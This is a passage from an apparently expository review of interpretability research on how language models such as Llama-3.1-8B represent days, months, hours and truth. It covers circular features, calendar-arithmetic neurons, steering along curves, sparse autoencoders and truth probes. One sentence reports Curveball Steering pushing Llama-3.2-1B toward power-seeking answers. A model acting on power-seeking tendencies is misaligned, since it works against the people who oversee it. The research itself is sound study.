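The team next looked for the neurons that do the adding. They searched layer 18 for neurons whose output weights point largely along the directions that carry the sum, and found 28, or 0.2 percent of the layer. All but one of the neurons selected in the same way for months, days and hours were among these 28. The table shows accuracy in percent with the 28 neurons switched off, and with all the other neurons in layer 18 switched off instead. The calendar questions in the table ask about steps of at most one cycle.

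| Task | Normal | 28 neurons off | All others in the layer off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Days | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |

The neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. No group has a period of 7, 12 or 24, which a calculation on the circle of days, months or hours would need. Each group writes to the plane of the circle that has the same period, and the group's outputs add up to an arrow that points roughly to the sum's position on that circle.

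Each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the number of steps. For example, in one neuron with period 5, the first reading is high for hours divisible by 5, such as 15:00, and the second is high for steps of 6 or 11 hours, which leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The identities for adding angles also require multiplying two such readings, so these neurons could perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J.

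This also bears on the dispute over heuristics. Each neuron on its own looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules. Two of the 28 respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off only these two moves probability from the right answer to its neighbors. But the groups of neurons produce angles, so they are more organized than a set of unrelated rules would be. The finding covers one layer of one model, and the 28 neurons probably don't include some with long periods, since most of the extra mistakes in addition came when both numbers were large.

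### Steering with probes for plain addition

The team also used its sine and cosine probes for plain addition to steer the model's answers to the calendar questions. For example, "Four months after March" has the sum 4 + 3 = 7, so the answer is July. Setting the angle on each circle to the angle for 6 should change the model's answer to June. Averaged over all the questions, the model shifted to the intended answers.

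But the team had to make each circle ten times its normal size to get this effect. Even then, steering worked well for "seven months after January" and mostly failed for "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues suggest that the features at layer 18 may not be enough to override the rest of the computation. Such a large change may also disrupt the model, but disruption alone would not produce the intended month. The experiment therefore still supports the claim that the calendar questions use the same circles as addition. It is weaker evidence that these circles contain everything the later layers need.

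### Where the circle of months fits in

The results of Engels and colleagues and of Feucht and colleagues are compatible because they concern different tokens and layers. At the word "August", the circle of months represents which month the question names. Moving August to October on this circle changes the sum from 14 to 16 and the answer from February to April, so the intervention works even though the model adds in base 10. By layer 18, the information has reached the last token, where the model does the addition.

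Feucht and colleagues also looked for a circle of months or days at the last token. They could not reliably find one for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had computed the sum. They searched only the first five principal components, so they could have missed a smaller circle, but the patching results do not depend on this search. They did not work out how the model converts 14 to February or test questions that count backward. They also did not test other models, which might still rotate a circle of months.

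### A curve that the model does calculate with

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, describes a task in which Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the curve itself to calculate. The task is to predict line breaks in text with lines of limited width. The model has to compute how many characters the current line already has, how long the earlier lines were, and whether the next word will fit. Its input consists of tokens, which do not directly show their length in characters.

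The model adds up the lengths of the tokens, and the running count lies on a curve in a space of few dimensions. Attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, then twist this curve, which lets the model estimate how much room is left on the line. The model represents the remaining room and the length of the next word in roughly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. For example, if a line holds 60 characters and 55 are taken, a seven-letter word belongs on the next line.

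Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues supported this account by intervening on the model's activations. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count. In calendar arithmetic, Llama takes an input from the circle of months but does the addition on other circles. The model in the line-break task compares positions by transforming the curve that represents them.

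## Testing whether the space between the known points means anything

The seven days of the week give seven average activations, and the researcher draws the ring through them. Software can draw a smooth curve through any seven points, so a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday may not represent anything in the model, or it might represent something such as midnight or a guess split between the two days. Gupta and colleagues argue that showing that such a point represents something requires evidence that ordinary text produces activations in the gap and that those activations have an intermediate effect on the output.

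### Steering along the curve and along a straight line

Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They recorded the activation at the last token before the answer, at layer 28 of 32. They kept the first 64 principal components and averaged the activations for each answer, which gave seven centroids. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that passes exactly through the centroids and closes into a loop.

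They did the same with the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words together. The Hellinger distance between two such lists p and q is

d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

An output that gives all the probability to Monday is at a distance of 1 from one that gives it all to Tuesday, and an even split between the two days is 0.54 from each. The average outputs for the seven days also form a ring, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to its neighbors.

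The team then compared distances between activations with distances between outputs measured along the output curve. They also steered the model from each value to others in 50 steps, once along the activation curve and once along a straight line. The last two columns of the table show the total distance of the resulting outputs from the output curve, so lower is better.

| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | Straying, steering along the curve | Straying, steering in a straight line |
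|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of the line, words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any day. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the company's own account of the research, shows this in an interactive demonstration.

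The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose all seven days were equally far apart, so that they formed no ring. A curve drawn through them in calendar order would still put Tuesday one step from Monday and Thursday three steps away. So would a curve through seven equally spaced outputs, and distances along the two curves would match almost perfectly.

The steering results show that the route matters, but they reveal little about the space between neighboring days. A straight line from Monday to Thursday misses the two days in between, but a zigzag from each day to the next would pass through them in order, just as the curve does. Between neighbors, the zigzag and the curve hardly differ. On a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Tuesday is at 90 percent of the radius. A researcher also drew the output curve, so an output split evenly between Monday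 and Tuesday can count as natural even if the model never produces one on its own.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They picked 20 outputs along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them, without using the activation curve. For weekdays, the paths they found resembled the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. This is better evidence, because nothing forced the search to follow the curve. But a path from Thursday to Sunday has to produce Friday and Saturday on the way, and the activations known to do that are already on the curve.

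The comparison was also uneven, because steering along the curve replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation, while steering in a straight line replaced all 4,096 numbers. The straight line may have done worse partly because it erased more. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) replaced the same 64 components in both cases, using the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, and the curve's advantage nearly disappeared. On their scale, the outputs strayed by 0.101 with either method for weekdays, and for months the straight line did slightly better (0.112 against 0.115). However, neither method steered that model well. The most likely next word was a day of the week at only 4 to 5 percent of the points along either path, so this experiment does not settle how much of the original advantage came from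 the curve.

### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues steered much earlier, at layer 2, and at the name of the day itself. Their prompts were the ordinary sentences from which they had computed the ring, 20 for each day. They changed the activation a at the day's name to

x = a + σ(u) − c

where c is the average activation for the day in the sentence and σ(u) is a point on the curve. This moves the activation around the ring but keeps whatever is particular to the sentence. They then measured the effect at the full stop, in the output and in the layer 28 activation.

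As the activation moved around the ring at a constant speed, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. A plot of the total change therefore looks like a staircase with seven steps. The contrast between days and gaps grew from layer to layer, so it arises at least partly before the model converts its last activation into words.

Researchers had seen such behavior before. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) moved from one text's activation to another's and found little change for most of the way, with a sudden shift somewhere in the middle. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that models with random weights have no such stable regions, and that the boundaries between them become sharper with more training and in larger models.

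To map the stable regions around the ring, Gupta and colleagues computed the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in the layer 28 activation for any tiny change at layer 2. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days. The regions of low sensitivity extended inward and outward from each day like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model was between days than at them.

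| Direction of the tiny change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Toward or away from the center | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction unrelated to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, the effect is large along the ring and modest in other directions, while in GPT-2 XL it exists only along the ring.

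The seven steps could arise simply because the output vocabulary contains seven separate words for days. Removing these words and their variants from the output shrank the effect, but the seven peaks remained. The peaks also appeared in random sets of other words.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity in a region is an imperfect sign that ordinary text produces activations there. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) found low sensitivity around artificial activations too, if they had the same overall statistics as real ones. But only real activations had a barrier of high sensitivity between any two of them. These real activations came from random positions in ordinary text, so barriers are not specific to days of the week. The seven barriers between the days are consistent with seven separate states,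 but any seven different words might have barriers between them. A stronger test would compare the days with a quantity that has no natural gaps.

### Two rings in the same model

One study reports smooth changes around the ring and the other reports steps, but they steered different activations, so the results may not conflict.

| | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Questions about days | Ordinary sentences |
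| Token | The last one, before the answer | The name of the day |
| Layer | 28 | 2 |
| What the ring represents | The answer | The day in the text |
| Change in output | Smooth | Seven steps |

Gupta and colleagues avoided the questions because a question might force the model to settle on one day. The seven days together receive 74 percent of the probability at the end of a question, compared with 2 percent at the end of the sentences they used. To check whether the prompts caused the disagreement, they repeated their measurements on the questions. Steering at the day's name in layer 2 again gave steps, with 3.56 times the sensitivity between days. Steering before the answer in layer 28 gave a smooth change. Both results therefore hold for the same model and prompts.

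The two rings also affect the answer at different layers. Steering the day's name produced the intended answer about 70 percent of the time up to layer 14, but never from layer 22 on. Steering before the answer did not work until layer 18 and reached 83 percent success by layer 31. This fits the finding that Llama adds the numbers at layer 18 and only later represents the answer as a day or month.

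Gupta and colleagues attribute the smoothness at layer 28 to that layer's closeness to the output. Few layers remain, so a change in the activation changes the word scores almost directly. A change at layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can shrink some differences and enlarge others. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) perturbs activations at layer 2 because stable regions are easier to see when more layers lie between the change and the measurement.

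Wurgaft and colleagues propose that positions along such curves are the right units for explaining what a model computes. Gupta's results count against this for the day named in a text, because most positions along the curve have nearly the same effect as the nearest day. For the answer at layer 28, positions between two days instead split the probability between them. This may reflect how the last layers turn activations into words, and it does not show that the model ever produces such in-between activations on its own.

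### Time of day

Engels and colleagues noted that the averages for days and months had nothing between them, so they tested whether times of day would fall between the weekdays. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and looked at layer 30. The early version lay closer to Sunday and the late one closer to Tuesday, and they concluded that the circle represents time as continuous.

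Gupta and colleagues repeated this in Llama with clock times, using sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]." The shifts were in the same direction but were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring worked like a clock with one turn per week, the hours just after and just before midnight should lie about 25 degrees on either side of the day's average. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size to those the clock times caused. The activations contain the time, but 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lies outside the plane of the ring.

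A small shift could still matter if the model used it, so the team tested whether it did by steering. They used 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour the model predicted, counting 625 ways of writing a time. Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed this hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A step of the same size off the ring, in the direction that separates "late" from "early", moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. This shows that the prompts and step size were suitable for detecting an effect, and that Llama has a usable direction for time of day outside the ring. The steering experiment did not cover Mistral, the model in which Engels and colleagues saw the shifts.

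### Uncertainty between two days

The gap between two days could also represent doubt about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. They recorded the layer 28 activation at the full stop. If doubt moved the activation around the ring, the activation for an even split should lie midway between the two days.

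Instead, the activations stayed close to one day's spoke or the other's and moved toward the center as the preference weakened. With an even split, their distance from the center was 21 to 27 percent smaller than in sentences that committed to one day. For pairs of days two apart in the week, that distance fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke stayed about the same. The team examined the two groups of even-split sentences separately because their combined average would lie between the groups even if no single activation did.

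Five other sets of phrases, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern for days two or three apart. For neighboring days, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly. This is a real limitation, because only neighboring days have a midpoint that is free to represent doubt. The point midway between Monday and Wednesday on the ring, for example, is Tuesday, so a model would be unlikely to represent "Monday or Wednesday" there.

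The sentences also describe someone's uncertain schedule, which is different from the model's own uncertainty about an answer. One could test the model's uncertainty with questions on which it splits its probability between two neighboring days, and check whether the activation before the answer lies between the average activations for those days.

### Weekdays in ordinary text

Something other than time or doubt might fill the gaps, so Gupta and colleagues searched more widely, using 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended with a day of the week. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and the rest to see where the activations fell.

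Activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average, and neighboring days are only 0.90 radii apart, so the gaps between days at first seemed full. The earlier words could cause this spread in two ways. They might move the activation around the ring, as one would expect if they supplied an intermediate value, or they might push all seven days in the same direction, moving the whole ring.

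To separate these, the team replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, which gave seven activations with the same words before them. Subtracting the average of the seven removes any shift they share, but would not remove a turn around the ring. After the subtraction, the typical spread fell from 0.65 to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven separate groups. So when a Monday seems to lie between two days, the context has usually moved the whole ring, and Monday is still in its normal place on it.

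The excerpts are short, and longer ones might make the model more likely to represent something between two days. Still, this test depends less than the others on the researchers guessing the right concept in advance.

### Quantities without gaps

Days of the week are a hard case for a continuous curve because the concept has only seven values. Modell defines a representation manifold as the image of a concept under a continuous map into activation space. Under this definition, time gives a curve, but the days of the week give only seven points. Gupta and colleagues accept that days may be especially likely to look discrete, and they leave quantities such as color to later research.

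There is some evidence for such quantities. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, steered between averages in tasks such as naming a color from its code and describing a temperature in words. They report that the outputs changed smoothly and predictably. Given the weekday results, it would be useful to know whether this holds at both early and late layers.

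Wurgaft and colleagues tested a continuous quantity outside language. They trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car climbs out of a valley, and fitted a curve relating its activations to the car's position. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. Steering in a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination. The points between the averages correspond to real positions here, which a viewer can check in the picture.

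### Other ways to steer along a curve

Oozeer and colleagues also developed curved steering for cases where nobody knows the order of the points. They trained a network to learn distances between activations from the differences between the model's outputs, then steered along the shortest paths under those distances. For weekdays, the outputs strayed about a twelfth as far from the output curve as with the spline or a straight line, but for letters and ages they strayed farther. Their method also replaced the whole activation, while the other two replaced 64 components, so the path may not account for all of the gain on weekdays.

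Before the study by Wurgaft and colleagues, *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a nonlinear version of PCA to steer traits such as power-seeking and rudeness. In Llama-3.2-1B, steering along a curve raised the probability of choosing a power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for a straight line. For rudeness in the same model, the straight line worked much better, raising the score by 86 points out of 100, compared with 26 for the curve.

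## Searching for shapes without naming the quantity first

A probe can find only what its user thought to label. PCA needs no labels, but to plot weekday activations, someone still has to choose prompts about weekdays. To find shapes that nobody suspected, researchers have to start from activations on ordinary text, where many concepts overlap, and separate the concepts. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder.

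### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer. It turns an activation x into a list of strengths f, then rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of D is a direction of length 1 in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D and the constants to minimize the average of

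‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength, which pushes most strengths to 0, so each activation becomes a sum of a few directions. Some versions instead keep only the k largest strengths.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applies this method to models such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia. For Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues used 65,536 directions, 16 times the number of values in an activation, and trained on over a billion tokens. Researchers work out what each direction means only after training, from the texts in which it is active.

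### Why a circle gets cut into pieces

Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1. Two perpendicular directions span the plane, but strengths cannot be negative, so they reach only a quarter of it. The autoencoder can shift the whole circle into that quarter with the constant c, but then both directions are active almost everywhere and their strengths add up to 2 on average. Four directions spaced 90 degrees apart need no shift, and the average total drops to 1.27. With eight directions it is 1.05, and with 24 it is 1.006. These figures assume perfect reconstruction from the nearest directions, which a real autoencoder only approximates. The penalty is therefore lower when the autoencoder divides the circle into more, smaller arcs.

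Experiments by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) match this arithmetic. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, they trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 directions on a circle. Each direction was active on its own arc, and the loss fell slightly as the arcs got shorter.

For seven points on a circle, using one direction per point reduces the total to 1, its minimum. Someone who inspects these directions one at a time will find a Monday detector and a Tuesday detector, but won't see that the days form a circle.

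### Putting the pieces back together

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues looked for groups of directions that point in similar ways. For Mistral, they linked each direction to the two with the highest cosine similarity to it, dropped links below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster, which gave about 2,700 clusters. On a perfect ring of the days of the week, the Monday and Thursday directions would have a cosine similarity of −0.90, but links through Tuesday and Wednesday would still put them in the same cluster. For GPT-2, the team sorted about 25,000 directions into 1,000 clusters using spectral clustering, which divides items into a chosen number of groups by their similarities.

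For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations using only that cluster's directions, skipping tokens on which none was active. This removes most other concepts. They then ran PCA on the rebuilt activations and examined the plane formed by each consecutive pair of the first five components.

They scored each plane with the separability and mixture indices, their two tests of whether a feature splits into simpler ones. For the separability index, they tried 1,000 rotations and sorted the points into a 40-by-40 grid each time.

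When the team combined the average scores, the GPT-2 clusters for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000. A different way of combining the scores ranked months 105th. The tests can shorten a search, but people had already spotted these three shapes while looking through about 500 clusters.

The team inspected about 2,000 clusters in Mistral and found that only those for days and months were clearly irreducible and interesting. The word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January, so other words can fall between the days or months on these rings.

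The procedure can miss shapes. With the Mistral settings, it would split up a circle covered by four or five evenly spaced directions, because neighboring directions have a cosine similarity of only 0 with four directions or 0.31 with five. The tests also examine only two dimensions at a time. Engels and colleagues did not know whether they found so few shapes because the method is weak or because few exist.

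### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three ways an autoencoder can represent a shape. In capture, the same small group of directions is active everywhere on the shape and spans the space containing the shape. In shattering, each direction is active in its own region of the shape. In dilution, several redundant directions cover each region, and the groups for different regions overlap.

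Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a space of 128 dimensions, and made two million points by adding positions on randomly chosen shapes. Their autoencoders had 512 directions, with a limit of between 3 and 25 on how many each could use per point. Unrelated shapes shared directions when the limit was too low, and the shapes were diluted when it was too high. The autoencoders captured the shapes best with a limit near 4. In a real model, nobody knows how many shapes are active at once, so the right limit is harder to choose.

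The team then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions, and analyzed the autoencoders that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. They used activations for concepts such as colors, temperatures and years, and added directions one at a time in order of how much each explained. On average, reconstruction kept improving even when there were many more directions than the shape had dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. In the activations for years, some directions were active every ten years, following the last digit, while others indicated the decade. Individual directions differed between autoencoders, but together they gave similar coordinates for the same shape.

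These results also cast doubt on grouping directions by cosine similarity. Two directions that capture a circle may be perpendicular, and detectors for different parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on the three most relevant directions for each of colors, days and temperature. Cosine similarity failed to separate the three concepts, and the two best measures took into account which directions are active together. The test was small, with only nine directions and three concepts known in advance.

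One of the two successful measures comes from the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if direction i is active and −1 if it is not, and hᵢ accounts for how often it is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if directions i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be, after accounting for the other directions. Strong couplings of either sign count as links, because a Monday detector and a Tuesday detector belong to the same shape even though they are rarely active together.

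However, avoidance is hard to detect for rare concepts. If two unrelated directions are each active on one token in 10,000, both will be active on the same token only about five times in 500 million tokens. Finding no overlap is therefore weak evidence of a link, especially with over 500 million pairs to check in a dictionary of 32,768 directions.

The method recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias without labels. It also found a shape that Bhalla and colleagues had not looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Their steering experiments covered only temperature, ages, years, colors and days, so they do not show whether the model uses the new shape. The team regards this kind of grouping as a workaround until better tools exist.

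### When curves crowd out rarer concepts

Cutting up common curves may also leave fewer directions for everything else. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of dividing N directions among concepts. If concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ and has a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it receives nᵢ directions, the autoencoder minimizes

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

One direction is enough to represent a concept that is either present or absent, but a curve can keep benefiting from more. If the curve is common, adding a hundredth direction for it may reduce the total loss more than adding the first direction for a rare concept.

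Suppose the frequency of the ith most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and each concept's loss falls as n^−β, where n is the number of directions assigned to it. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts that receive at least one direction grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the total number of directions. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, ten times as many directions cover about 6.3 times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a curve, an autoencoder with 100 million directions found just 3 million concepts.

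Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real autoencoders have this problem. In their experiments, when points varied in their distance from the center, the loss stopped improving early and the autoencoders did not cut up the shape. Points on the ring of weekdays in GPT-2 also vary in their distance from the center. The dilution in Llama shows that autoencoders use more directions than a shape needs, but not how many rare concepts they miss as a result.

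One remedy is to apply sparsity to groups of directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), a study of vision models, divides the dictionary into blocks and selects those whose strengths form the longest vectors. For points on a circle, the strengths (cos θ, sin θ) always form a vector of length 1, so one block of two directions can cover the whole circle and splitting it into pieces brings no benefit. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) studies a version that uses the same directions to read and rebuild an activation. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty that lets each block adapt to the number of dimensions its concept needs. Such blocks identify the space a shape lies in, but researchers still have to find out whether the points within it form a ring, an arc or a cloud.

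### Comparing candidate shapes

Once a search has suggested a quantity, researchers can label it and ask which shape fits best. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, describe each candidate shape by the distances it implies. If dates run from 0 on January 1 to 1 on December 31, a line puts those two days as far apart as possible. A circle puts them side by side, with the distance

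d = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ))

where δ is the difference between the two labels. For each candidate, the method fits a linear map W that minimizes

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

It then measures stress, the mismatch between projected and expected distances on held-out examples, divided by the total squared expected distance.

Tiblias and colleagues gave models short descriptions of three people's activities and asked questions about them. In activations at the end of questions about who did something first, a circle generally fitted the dates best. When the question asked who was born in spring, separate clusters fitted better. Durations fitted a logarithmic line, though the team warns that this may be an artifact of choosing logarithmically spaced durations. For cities, a sphere fitted best in all three models tested, which agrees with the globe found by linear probes.

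This method cannot discover a shape that is not on its list of candidates. Several candidates often scored almost equally well, and Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model may contain more than one arrangement of the same quantity.

### When distances carry meaning

Activations can form the right shape even if distances between them don't match distances between concepts. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give conditions under which the distances do match. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two, such as the number of days between dates. They assume that values correspond one-to-one and continuously to activation vectors scaled to length 1. They also assume that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the vectors is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance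 d² between the values.

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Since g(0) = 1, this is 2 − 2g(d²), or approximately −2g′(0)d² when d is small. Each small step between concept values therefore becomes a step √(−2g′(0)) times as long in activation space. Adding up the steps gives

length of path in activation space = √(−2g′(0)) × length of path between concept values

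The result concerns paths along the shape. A straight line across a ring can give a different answer.

To test this, Modell and colleagues estimated path lengths by linking each point to its nearest neighbors. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, these lengths correlated at 0.97 with distances around the calendar. For years in GPT-2, the years were in almost perfect order along the curve, but the path lengths did not match the number of years between them. They matched much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when the team replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the nine years from 1990 to 1999 cover almost five times the distance of the nine from 1900 to 1909.

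This evidence is weaker because the team chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed. Relabeling the points on a single open curve can always make the distances along it match, so the result is interesting only because the formula is simple.

A single false link between distant parts of a curve creates a shortcut that can ruin the estimated distances. Two-dimensional plots can also hide bends. Modell and colleagues found that the rings of days and months in Mistral, which look fairly round in two dimensions, also bend in a third.

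### Guarding against shapes in noise

Anyone who inspects thousands of clusters will probably see some interesting patterns by chance. Patterns for weekdays and months can be checked against the calendar order, but a newly discovered shape has no known order to check against. One could describe the shape using one set of texts, ask people to rank new texts by that description, and compare their ranking with the activations. One could also shuffle each direction's strengths across tokens, which destroys the links between directions, and count how many clusters the search still finds.

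When labels are available, researchers can shuffle those instead. Tiblias and colleagues did this for a surface that combined an event's duration with its starting date. In Llama-3.2-3B, the score −log(stress), where higher is better, was 2.17 with the real labels and 0.47 with random ones. To compare shapes, they repeated ten-fold cross-validation five times, tested the differences in rank for statistical significance, and resampled the data 500 times to break ties. These steps make the ranking more reliable, but the top-ranked shape may still be wrong.

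They also added noise to the activation of each time expression at the first layer. Noise in as few as two of the fitted dimensions reduced accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore needs information in the fitted dimensions. But this test cannot show that the shape itself matters, because noise would also reduce accuracy if the model stored each month as a separate point and made no use of how the points were arranged.

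## Fitting a direction that separates true statements from false ones

Truth has only two values, so if activations record whether a statement is true, the simplest arrangement is two groups of points, with a direction leading from the false statements to the true ones. To find that direction, researchers write equal numbers of true and false statements, run each through the model, save one layer's activation at the final full stop, and fit a direction to the true and false labels. They then check whether the direction also separates true from false statements on other subjects, and whether adding it to an activation changes the model's answer.

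Recording whether a statement is true could help a language model predict the text that follows. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that after "The sun orbits the Earth", a model is likely to predict a remark about an old misconception, while after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to continue with the other planets. Their probe, one of the early ones fitted to labeled true and false statements, was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe. They wrote 6,084 statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and always tested the probe on a topic left out of the fitting. Using activations from the middle layer of Llama-2-7B, the probe had an average accuracy of 83 percent, ranging from 69 percent for chemical elements to 92 percent for cities. The same kind of network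 reached only 54 percent with embeddings from BERT, an older language model.

### Writing statements that differ only in truth

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023, final version 2024), Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements so that little besides truth would vary within a set. One set follows the template "The city of [city] is in [country]." Another gives English translations of Spanish words, and a third compares two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Other sets negate these statements or join two of them with "and" or "or".

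Even in such simple sentences, the wording can correlate with the label. Suppose 30 percent of the true city statements end in "China". If the wrong countries came evenly from a list of 50, about 2 percent of the false statements would end in "China", so 94 percent of all statements with that ending would be true. A probe could then score well by detecting the word "China". Marks and Tegmark avoided this by picking each wrong country as often as it occurs in the true statements. In the "and" statements, they made each half true independently with a probability of 1/√2, or 71 percent, so the whole statement is true half the time.

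Truth is harder to separate from likelihood. "France" is the true ending of "The city of Paris is in", and it is also the ending to which a model assigns the highest probability. In Llama-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words. A probe fitted to these sets might therefore detect likely text instead of truth. Negated statements help to separate the two, because the model also assigns "France" a higher probability than other countries after "The city of Paris is not in", where it makes the statement false. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words.

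As a second safeguard, Marks and Tegmark made 10,000 texts that state no facts and end in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. If a probe fitted to these texts could tell true statements from false ones, likelihood alone could explain the result.

One can also fit a classifier to the words alone to measure how well they predict whether a statement is true. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a comparable test for a different property, the way a model resolves conflicting instructions. A classifier that received only the types of instruction involved reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80. The best activation probe reached 0.97, which is a much smaller gain over that classifier than over guessing.

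### Choosing the token and the layer

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to find where Llama-2-13B stores whether a statement is true. Their prompt contained two statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced one activation at a time with the matching one from a prompt that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far the answer shifted toward TRUE.

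Three groups of activations had a large effect. The first, at the name of the city, probably represents the city itself. The second, at the end of the prompt, already encodes the answer. The third, at the statement's last word and full stop, depends on the whole statement and comes before the answer, so Marks and Tegmark took their activations from the latest layer in this group, layer 15. They used the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes clustered by that word, regardless of whether the statements were true.

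However, the full stop is not always the right place. In Llama-2-70B, patching it had this effect for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words. The patching prompt includes a request to judge truth, but the activations used for fitting come from statements alone, so the fitted direction cannot depend on the model having been asked.

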